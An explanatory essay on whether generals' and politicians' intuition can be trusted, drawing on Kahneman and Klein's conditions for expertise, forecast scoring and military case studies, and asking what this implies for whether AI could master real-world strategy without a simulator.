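# Can human intuition be trusted in war and politics, and what does the answer say about AI strategy?

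## Why does human skill in war and politics matter to an argument about AI?

Strategic competence is the ability to choose actions that advance one's aims against opponents who are also choosing. Generals, presidents, diplomats and campaign managers all need it. Many of their decisions rest on intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind at once, without awareness of the cues behind them. Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how far to trust such judgements. Their findings now also bear on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could become a much better strategist than any human.

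Computer programs became superhuman at chess and Go by playing millions of games against themselves inside an exact copy of the game. War and politics have no such copy, so success at board games may not carry over to them. This is the simulator objection. The reply is that people learned strategy without a simulator, so perhaps a machine could too. Bismarck, for example, unified Germany without millions of practice attempts. But people may never have learned strategy very well. If generals and politicians are poor at it, their example is weak evidence of what any mind can learn without practice games.

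### What the game-playing programs had

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. It uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, to give a probability for each move in a position and an estimate of the final result. The numbers start at random, so the early games are nonsense. Before each move, the program tries out 800 continuations. This search relies on the rules, which determine the exact position after any sequence of moves, when a game is over, and whether it is a win, a draw or a loss. After each game, training shifts the network's estimates towards the real result and its move probabilities towards the moves that the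 search favoured. The improved network then plays both sides of the next games. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, roughly 1,400 a second, and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours.

A simulator here means a model of a task that is accurate enough to learn from and lets an agent practise easily and without limit. AlphaZero used its simulator both to look ahead before a move and to practise whole games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) showed that looking ahead didn't require the simulator. It presented a successor, MuZero, which learned its own model of each game, used that model to plan, and matched AlphaZero without knowing the rules. But MuZero could still practise on the real game without limit and get a definite result each time, which is not possible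 in war.

A chess program's skill also doesn't readily transfer to other tasks. AlphaZero's training method can be used for different games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Each game needed its own training run in its own simulator. If the same holds for war, a machine strategist would need a simulator of war, and practice at chess would not be a substitute.

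Self-play training can work for games about armies. In the online game Generals.io, two players raise armies on a grid and try to capture each other's general. A program trained by self-play has reached first place on the game's one-against-one ladder, according to the developer's account, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. It trained for 260 billion steps, in a simulator that the developer had made 10,000 times faster. But nobody can write down the rules of an actual war and run it millions of times to see who wins. Silver, AlphaZero's lead author, and Sutton wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems, though they expect that agents learning from real-world experience will.

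### What follows if people are bad at strategy

In its cautious form, the simulator objection says that victories in games are poor evidence that AI can master strategy in the real world. Human history has no bearing on that claim, which is only about what can be inferred from games. The bolder form says that AI *cannot* master strategy without a simulator. Humans would be a counterexample to this if they did master strategy without one.

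The record of generals and politicians matters because of that proviso. A poor record would remove the only known case of minds learning strategy from life experience alone. But it would also make it easier for an AI to become a superhuman strategist, because it would only have to be better than humans.

Which of these effects matters more depends on why people do badly. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had good feedback. If war and politics fail those conditions so badly that nobody could learn much from them, a machine would run into the same difficulty. But if the lessons are there and people miss them, through overconfidence or limited memory, a machine might not share those faults and could do better than they have.

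### Good compared with what?

How good people are at strategy also depends on whether we compare them with the best possible play, with a novice or a simple rule, or with the opponents they actually face. These comparisons can give different answers, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Board games show that a superhuman player can be far from perfect. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. At Go, it won 60 games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, and lost 40. A perfect player would never lose from the side the rules favour, but AlphaZero lost with both black and white, so it was still making mistakes despite being far stronger than any human.

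In war and politics, nobody knows what perfect play would look like. Even perfect play would sometimes lose, because part of any outcome is impossible to predict, however able or well informed the forecaster. One crux of the dispute is how far human strategists fall short of perfect play. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, think the gap is small. They argue that the world is chaotic, so past some horizon even a very capable agent predicts no better than a simple heuristic, and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, grants that prediction has limits but denies that humans must be close to them. Both could be right, since perfect play might be only slightly better than human play for a ten-year plan but much better for next month's offensive.

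A less demanding test is whether experience has taught the expert anything. We can compare a seasoned analyst with a student, or with a mechanical rule such as "expect things to stay as they are", but the result can depend on which comparison we choose. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting forecasts from political experts. According to Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, these experts outperformed undergraduates, but even the best of them did far worse than the better statistical models.

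The side that does better wins a war or an election, even if both sides are incompetent. Chess players measure this kind of relative skill with Elo ratings. The formula that Silver and colleagues used gives the probability that one player beats another based only on the gap between their ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. A string of victories therefore cannot by itself show whether the victor was good or the enemies were bad.

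The reply that humans learned strategy from life requires only that experienced people do better than novices and simple rules. Evidence that they fall well short of the best possible play would not refute it, and would if anything suggest that a machine has room to improve on them. To refute the reply, the rejoinder has to show that experience adds little or nothing. Whether an AI strategist could dominate, however, depends on its opponents, and Barak and Edelman argue that these would be people with AI tools of their own. A machine could outplay every unaided general and still have no decisive edge over a general with a good machine adviser.

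### How to score a forecast

Most of the quantitative evidence about judgement in war and politics concerns forecasts, because anyone can check a forecast against what happened. Forecasting is not the same as strategy, but the two are related. Sotala treats expertise as the ability to predict which actions will best further one's goals.

The outcome of a single forecast reveals little about the forecaster's judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The standard remedy is to collect many judgements and score them together.

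Researchers look for two qualities in a set of forecasts. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A person can have either without the other. For example, someone who gives the yearly frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella because it is the same on wet and dry days.

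The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\bar{B}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

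The officials' 90% judgements were right 57% of the time. If a forecaster always says 90% and has the same record, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.1², or 0.01, when the event happens and 0.9², or 0.81, when it does not. The expected score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354, which is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If the forecaster always said 57% instead, the expected score would be about 0.245. That improvement comes entirely from stating less confidence, because the forecaster knows no more about the world.

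Mandel and Barnes use a standard formula that splits the score into its sources:

$$\bar{B}=VI-DI+CI$$

The variance term *VI* depends only on how often the events happen, and is largest when they happen half the time. *DI* measures discrimination, which lowers the score, and *CI* measures calibration error, which raises it. For the forecaster who always says 90%, *VI* is 0.57 × 0.43, or 0.245. *DI* is zero, because always giving the same number doesn't distinguish events that happen from events that don't. *CI* is the square of the gap between 0.90 and 0.57, or 0.109, and the total is again 0.354.

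Suppose that the questions fall into two equal groups, with events happening 80% of the time in one and 34% in the other, so the overall rate is still 57%. A forecaster who can tell the groups apart and says 80% and 34% scores 0.192. If the same forecaster overconfidently says 95% and 5%, the score rises to about 0.246, which is very slightly worse than that of someone who cannot tell the groups apart and says 57% throughout. Overconfidence can cancel the benefit of knowledge to the score, so a forecaster with a mediocre Brier score may still know a lot.

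The variance term also makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. If the events happen only 5% of the time, a person who says 5% every time scores 0.048 with no insight into any particular case. An excellent score may therefore reflect easy questions, so a fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same ones. Some papers also use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, on which saying 50% every time earns 0.5. The forecasting-tournament results in an early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* use that scale, so readers need to halve them before comparing them with the figures above.

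## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

Scoring forecasts requires many outcomes, and few generals or politicians make the same kind of decision often enough to provide them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein proposed assessing an intuition without waiting for the result, by asking whether the expert could have learned to make that kind of judgement well.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree. Klein belonged to a school called naturalistic decision making, whose members study experienced people at work and tend to admire them. Kahneman had helped found the rival school, heuristics and biases, whose members mostly run laboratory experiments and look for systematic errors. After working together for several years, they found that their sharpest differences were emotional rather than intellectual.

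### Fire commanders and clinicians

Klein's optimism came from studying firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. The U.S. Army paid for the study as part of its research on aids for military decisions. Textbooks of the time recommended listing the options, scoring each on several criteria and choosing the best. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done more than one thing, and the officers compared options at fewer than 12% of them. At more than 80%, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. Most officers didn't feel that they had made a decision.

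Klein and colleagues called this the recognition-primed decision model. The commander matches the scene to a type built up from hundreds of earlier fires. The match brings to mind a goal, the cues worth watching, an expectation of what will happen next and a typical response, with others to try next. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first response at this fire. If it works, the commander gives the order. If it almost works, the commander adapts it, and if it can't be made to work, the commander imagines the next one. The commander never has to compare two options side by side.

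One commander found a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a road sign at a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. He first thought of the standard harness, imagined fitting it, and realised that it fastened from the front, so his crew would have to turn her over. He rejected a standard rescue strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind, and sent for one. This took less than a minute. But the belt was made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. Recognition had quickly led the commander to a plausible option but not the best one, and he realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have done the job.

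The expectations can also show the commander that he has misread the scene. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what looked like the center of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise level and the effect of the water did not match as they normally do.

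These stories don't establish how often such decisions are right. Klein and colleagues aimed to describe how officers decide and did not score the decisions, though they came across some errors of judgement. Researchers of this school also tend to choose experts by asking their peers who is good. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a danger in studies that choose experts by reputation and then look only at how they reason. Their definition of expertise includes superior, reproducible performance.

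Kahneman's pessimism went back to the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included success at university, relapse and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

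Both findings can be true if they concern different kinds of work. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) pointed out that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on experts in static subjects, such as physics. Kahneman and Klein wanted to identify which features of a task make an expert's intuition trustworthy.

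### Intuition as recognition

They started from a definition by Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Simon wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", which makes it no more mysterious, in principle, than a child recognising a dog. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, which is why a good move comes to mind before any calculation.

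If skilled intuition is recognition, it requires an environment that contains valid cues to recognise. The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn what those cues mean, through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback.

Validity here means a stable relation between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between those cues and the results of possible actions. The expert doesn't have to be able to name the cues. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but at first they couldn't explain how. By going through particular cases with them, researchers found a set of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders, by contrast, probably have no cues to learn, because if public information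 reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up.

A valid environment can still be very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best bets reliably improve the chance of winning, and players can learn to spot them. Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, and long-term political forecasts with stock prices.

The amount of practice needed varies greatly. A child can learn to tell dogs from cats from a few examples, while a chess master may need 10,000 hours. Long experience also doesn't help with a kind of case the expert has never seen. Firefighters who knew ordinary building fires well had no chance to learn how a burning skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its supports is damaged.

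### Why confidence is a poor guide

People have intuitions whether or not they are skilled at the judgment they are making. When asked to guess the university grades of a student who could read fluently at four, most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as the early reading. Early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the guess should be much closer to the average. Without noticing, people have answered an easier question, which is how impressive the child was. That answer comes to mind just as a skilled intuition would, and people can't tell the two apart by how they feel.

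Kahneman had experienced this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he helped to select candidates for officer training. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) recalls watching groups of soldiers solve a problem without an appointed leader, a method the British Army had developed in the Second World War. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how they would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Surprisingly, this news didn't weaken his confidence in his judgment of each later candidate, an experience he named the illusion of validity.

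In a joint interview with Klein for McKinsey, he attributed confidence mainly to how simple and coherent a story a person can construct. Poor evidence can easily produce a coherent story. For instance, three reports that all repeat the same informant will agree, and an analyst who doesn't know they share a source will feel surer than one who has three independent reports that partly conflict.

More recent experiments show that people's confidence can easily change while their skill stays the same. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, researchers gave people feedback that was more often positive in some blocks of a task and more often negative in others. People rated their performance much higher after the positive blocks than after the negative ones, although their accuracy was the same. A politician surrounded by flatterers gets similarly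 skewed feedback. But these were short laboratory tasks, so we can't tell from them how quickly repeated failures over a career would correct the error.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can be quick and clear but wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments in which experience misleads "wicked", and gave the example of a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared. He would feel a patient's tongue, predict typhoid, and turn out to be right. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and each new case strengthened his belief in his method.

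The physician had plenty of practice and clear feedback, but the feedback had nothing to do with the skill he believed he had. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes this idea more exact by distinguishing the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which the person applies the lesson. An environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

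Their example is a manager who hires people based on a test. The manager never finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed, so half of the evidence about the test is missing. The people hired may do well because they receive excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is. Or the local university may lower its standards, so that this year's applicants differ from those the manager has seen before. Larger samples reduce random error, but they may not help with any of these problems, because the additional cases can have the same bias.

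This refines the 2009 account by separating how predictable the world is from how faithfully experience represents it. Hogarth and colleagues note that a kind environment can contain so much random noise that people predict worse in it than in some wicked ones. Even so, an expert in the noisy environment will have learned roughly the right lesson, while an expert in the wicked one may keep erring in the same direction.

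Learners can also make their environment wicked through their own choices. A manager who abandons a new process after a bad first result will never find out whether it would have worked. Researchers call this the hot stove effect.

One remedy is to construct a kind environment. Hogarth and Soyer took probability problems that people usually get wrong and let participants watch simulated outcomes one after another, and their answers became quite accurate. Under the framework, though, such practice helps only as far as the simulation matches the situation in which people will use the lesson.

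### Skill in one task and not in the next

Shanteau also reviewed which professions show real expertise. The table gives his two lists, as Kahneman and Klein report them, and some of the features he thought separated the tasks.

| | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
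| What they judge | Mostly things, which stay as they are | Mostly behaviour, which changes |
| Typical problem | Repetitive and fairly predictable | Unique and less predictable |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |

Intelligence analysts are on the list of poor performers and photo interpreters are on the list of good ones, even though the two might work for the same agency and study the same army. Identifying a tank in a photograph is a repetitive task with a definite answer, unlike predicting what the army will do with the tank.

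Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and none in others, and they believe it is the norm. Auditors can be good at checking what customers owe and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will sell its products but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

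Fractionation helps explain overconfidence. An intelligence analyst may know a great deal about a conflict and get good feedback on short-term judgements, which rightly builds confidence. Feedback on long-term judgements is delayed, sparse and ambiguous, so the analyst can become just as confident in those with little to correct the mistake. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Structural engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to give opinions outside their field, perhaps because their errors are obvious and have direct consequences for them.

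### When formulas do better

The evidence against expert judgement has grown considerably since Meehl's review. Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* compared professionals with formulas across 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did clearly better in 63, the two were about level in 65, and the professionals did better in only 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes formulas as almost invariably equal or superior to human judges. That is fair, but in nearly half of the studies the formulas were only about equal.

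The main advantage of a formula is consistency. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from 11 personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that person's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, even though each was derived only from that clinician's judgements.

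Psychologists use a piece of algebra called the lens model to separate the sources of accuracy. In its simplest form,

$$r = G \times R_e \times R_s$$

Here *r* is the correlation between an expert's judgements and the real outcomes. *R<sub>e</sub>* measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, which reflects the validity of the environment. *G* measures how closely the expert's weighting of the cues agrees with the best one, and *R<sub>s</sub>* measures how consistently the expert applies their own weighting. If *R<sub>e</sub>* is 0.5, *G* is 0.9 and *R<sub>s</sub>* is 0.7, the expert's judgements have a correlation of about 0.32 with the outcomes. A formula that applies the expert's weights with perfect consistency raises this to 0.45, but no weighted sum of these cues can exceed 0.5. This version of the equation assumes that the expert knows nothing useful beyond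 the cues in the formula. An expert who does may still beat the formula.

Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that people are simply inept. The formulas in these studies were also often wrong, though less often than the clinicians. People generally find strong, simple cues if they have enough practice and quick, truthful feedback, so the formulas did not do better by finding strong cues that the clinicians had missed. Formulas are better at detecting weak cues and using them consistently. They also do better when the environment is so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention. Automatic trains at airports are an example.

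Building a formula isn't always possible. Kahneman and Klein list five conditions:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable and measurable outcome
- a body of similar cases
- a benefit that justifies the cost
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete.

Formulas work well for loan decisions because a bank has thousands of similar applications and can check who repaid. Replacing loan officers with formulas has made these decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. Kahneman and Klein still want people to supervise any such system and watch for changes in the environment, which is difficult because operators become less vigilant when a machine makes the decisions.

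### How well the conditions have held up

Good conditions for learning do not guarantee skill. *Expertise*, a chapter of online course notes on decision-making, describes an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991) in which 72 business students bid for a company 20 times and saw the result after every bid. In the standard version of this problem, the company is worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner and 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any bid that covers it. A bid of $60 succeeds only when the company is worth $60 or less to the owner. On average, such a company is worth $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, who has paid $60 for it. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. Only 5 students learned this.

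The course notes treat this as a failure to learn under the right conditions, but the conditions were arguably not right. Twenty attempts are hardly prolonged practice, and the feedback was immediate but not unequivocal, because about a third of successful bids make a profit. Baseball scouts are a better example. They had ample opportunity to learn, yet they overlooked important variables and paid too much attention to a player's appearance.

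The scouts also show why the theory is hard to apply. Validity is hard to measure in advance, and experts' poor performance alone can't show that it is low, because the scouts performed poorly in an environment that did contain useful cues. Yet Kahneman and Klein treat the failure of Tetlock's political experts to beat newspaper readers as a sign that the events were unpredictable. A formula that predicts well can prove that cues exist, but a formula may fail only because its designer chose the wrong variables.

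Recent papers more often apply the two conditions than test them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), for example, uses them to argue that evaluating AI systems requires human experts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers newer evidence on judgements that people cannot fully explain. It uses 317 million human verdicts on texts in seven fields, from mathematics to humour, and compares predictions based on written criteria and computer checks with those of a model trained directly on the texts. The difference in how well they predict the verdicts is a rough measure of how much of a field's judgement is hard to put into words. Criteria and checks could account for at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, while the gaps were largest in creative writing and peer review. But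 the study was not designed to test Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and it measured agreement with human verdicts, not whether those verdicts were right.

### Intuition is not the only way to decide

Kahneman and Klein's account covers intuition, not deliberate analysis. An officer with no feel for how long a siege will last can still calculate how much food is in the city. Analysis also fails when events are too irregular to reason about. But analysts can learn from records of events they never experienced, so they depend much less on personal practice and quick feedback.

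People can have bad intuitions even about things they know how to calculate. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose for various experiments. The researchers' intuitive answers were poor and broke rules they certainly knew. They needed to calculate the sample sizes instead of relying on intuition.

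The fire officers compared options more often when they lacked relevant experience. One incident, a fire at an oil pumping station, burned for about a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. The officers compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points in that fire, nearly always in group discussion, and at 10 of the 134 in all the other incidents combined. They eventually brought in consultants.

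Intuition and analysis can also work together. In an interview for the Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes redesigning the Israeli army's interviews of recruits. He told the interviewers to ask set questions and rate six traits separately. When one complained that he was turning them into robots, he said that after finishing the ratings they could close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be. The new interviews were clearly better than the old unstructured ones. Kahneman and Klein also both recommend Klein's "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and each spend two minutes writing down why.

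Kahneman and Klein still differ over problems that are more or less unique, as many large strategic decisions seem to the people making them. In the McKinsey interview, Klein said that major business decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, as long as they then examine those intuitions. Kahneman was warier of trusting experts on problems unlike those they had already handled many times. He also thought that organisations tend to promote lucky risk-takers, whose successes then convince everyone, including the risk-takers, that their instincts are good.

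## Do war and politics meet the conditions for skilled intuition?

Kahneman and Klein described warfare, like poker, as "both highly valid and substantially uncertain". They did not argue that intuition must fail in war, but they judged long-term political forecasts to have almost no validity.

These verdicts concern different tasks. An officer may know that attacking before the enemy has dug in improves the odds, yet have no idea who will govern the country in 20 years. Kahneman and Klein illustrate how hopeless long-range forecasting is by asking readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Their example is a good reason not to forecast a century ahead, but it has little bearing on whether an officer can judge the next hour.

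Kahneman and Klein cite no measurement of how reliably cues predict outcomes in warfare, though, and "warfare" covers everything from placing a machine gun to deciding whether to start a war. Even where useful cues exist, a commander could get too little practice or feedback to learn them.

Military writers usually distinguish tactics (how to fight a battle), operations (how to combine battles and movements into a campaign) and grand strategy (how a state combines force, diplomacy and economic power). The table gives rough judgements for these three levels and for two kinds of political work.

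| | Stability of cues | Practice in a career | Feedback | Do opponents adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Fairly high: terrain and weapon ranges change slowly | Often hundreds of decisions, mostly in exercises | Minutes to days, fairly clear | Yes, within limits set by terrain and weapons |
| Operations | Mixed: supply and distance are stable, enemy plans are not | A few campaigns, plus staff exercises | Weeks to months, with many causes mixed together | Yes, often during the campaign |
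| Grand strategy | Low or unknown: states, leaders and weapons differ each time | A handful of major decisions | Years to decades, often disputed | Yes, and neutral states react too |
| Election campaigning | Mixed: party loyalties are fairly stable, issues and media less so | Dozens of races for a consultant, a few for a candidate | Days for one message, a single result for a whole campaign | Yes, rivals copy or counter what works |
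| Diplomacy | Mixed: interests last longer than leaders | Many meetings, few major crises | Quick on whether there is a deal, slow on whether it was a good one | Yes, and they hide what they would accept |

### The commander's glance

The classic claim for a commander's intuition comes from *On War* by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic Wars. He estimated that three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends are hidden in uncertainty. News arrives bit by bit, and often makes a commander more doubtful without showing what to do instead. There is seldom time to look for more. A good commander therefore needs *coup d'œil*, French for a glance, by which Clausewitz meant the ability to quickly see a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would find only after long reflection. He thought it belonged mainly in tactics, but that strategy needed it too, because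 strategists sometimes have to decide quickly.

Clausewitz treated this ability as part of genius. But if it is a form of recognition, as Simon's definition of intuition suggests, officers should be able to acquire it through practice. *Unravelling the Mystery of Battlefield Coup D'oeil* (Athens, 1992), a monograph by a US Marine Corps major, linked the ability to the model Klein had developed from interviews with fire officers.

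Klein had by then found that soldiers decided in the same way. *Strategies of Decision Making* (Klein, 1989) describes a five-hour exercise in which the planning staff of an army brigade made 27 decisions. About 20 took less than a minute, and perhaps two took more than five minutes. Only one decision showed any sign that the staff had compared options side by side.

In one of these decisions, the operations officer wanted to delay an enemy advance. He picked a narrow point on a wooded road, where his side could blow a crater in the road, mine the ground beside it and shell the enemy as they slowed down. Colleagues objected that no observers could get there to direct the artillery. Somebody suggested mines that can be scattered from a distance, but those don't work among trees. The officer gave up the site only after this second problem came up, and chose open ground instead. The fire commanders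 had worked in the same way.

This shows how officers decide, but not whether they decide well. Chess allows a better test, because strong players can grade the moves. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, reports an experiment in which 16 players each looked at four positions and named the first move that came to mind. Grandmasters had awarded points to only 20 of the 124 legal moves, about one in six, but 41 of the 64 first moves were among those 20. So an experienced player's first idea is usually playable. For combat, the nearest evidence in Klein's review is a 1994 study by Driskell, Salas and Hall, who trained experienced navy officers to examine all the evidence systematically before deciding. These officers did worse than officers who could look only at what they thought they needed. That supports recognition over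 one slower method, but it doesn't show how good the officers were in absolute terms.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* recounts that the plane was on a routine flight to Dubai along a designated commercial airway. The Vincennes had Aegis, one of the most advanced combat systems in the navy, but its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

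The crew of the Vincennes had cues available that could have corrected them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first announced that the plane had been diving. The navy's investigation found that it had been climbing, according to Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crew members reported an identification signal associated with F-14s, but the plane was steadily sending a different one. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the plane to be non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

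The crew lacked practice at reading those cues during a fight. They had been in the Gulf only since late May and first saw combat that morning, against Iranian gunboats. The investigation blamed the stress of combat for the misreadings, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. A sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the plane was late and the two airports were in different time zones. As the captain received the report of an F-14, a gun jammed, and he turned the ship so sharply that loose objects flew across the room. These details come from Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

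Klein also describes 103 judgements by officers on Aegis cruisers about what they were facing, mostly in real encounters with potentially hostile forces. The officers matched features of the situation to a familiar type 87% of the time. In 12% of cases they built a story to explain the evidence, for example that an aircraft on an erratic course might be a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Matching is fast enough to deal with an incoming missile, but if a crew member reports the wrong signal, the officer will misidentify the aircraft. The Vincennes incident was therefore partly a failure to pass on accurate information. It shows that people who haven't practised under similar conditions can misjudge a tactical situation even when it contains valid cues. The US Navy responded with a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

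### What exercises can teach

Few officers have fought in hundreds of battles, but they can take part in many exercises. Kahneman and Klein count such practice as a source of skill. They attribute fire commanders' skill to both real and virtual experience, including fires the commanders had only imagined or talked about.

*Decision Making in Armored Platoon Command* examines training exercises in which a student commanded a tank platoon while the trainer assessing him and a researcher rode on the same tank. The trainer saw the same events as the student, so the researchers could compare their judgements at 57 decision points. Students in these exercises get much faster and clearer feedback than commanders do in most wars. The students compared options in about half of their decisions, more often than experienced officers had in earlier research. They also relied on a remembered case in nearly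 half, which sometimes helped and sometimes got in the way. We would expect this if practice gradually builds a stock of reliable patterns, though the study's design couldn't prove that experienced officers' choices led to better results.

Rehearsal also teaches units to work together. In *Strategy*, the military strategist Edward Luttwak partly blames excessive secrecy for the failure of the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Army, air force and marine units had not rehearsed together and first met in the Iranian desert. Their procedures clashed, the chain of command was unclear, and people misunderstood or ignored orders.

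Even a good tactical exercise leaves out the fear of death. Luttwak points out that soldiers under fire may fail to do very simple things unless morale, loyalty to the group and leadership overcome their instinct to survive. A commander who has learned only from exercises may therefore have good intuitions about terrain and timing but poor ones about what frightened troops will do.

Exercises about strategy have a deeper problem, which is that their feedback depends on the designer's theory of politics. In a tank exercise, the hills and vehicles are real, and observers can work out fairly well who would have hit whom. In a wargame about an ultimatum, somebody has to decide how the foreign government, its allies and its public would respond. The players get quick and clear feedback, but if the designer's theory is wrong, they learn the wrong lesson, and playing repeatedly makes them more confident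 in it. In Hogarth's terms, the game is then a wicked environment.

Strategic wargames can still be useful even if their endings are unrealistic. Players may discover that two ministries each expected the other to warn an ally, or think of a response that nobody had considered. But the ending has to be realistic for players to learn which strategies win.

### When the enemy learns too

In his main argument, Luttwak challenges the idea that warfare has stable cues at all. He asks readers to imagine an army that can advance along a good road or a bad one. The good road would be the obvious choice anywhere but in war, where the enemy also knows which road is better and will probably guard it. The bad road may therefore be the better choice precisely because it is bad. Luttwak calls this the paradoxical logic of strategy.

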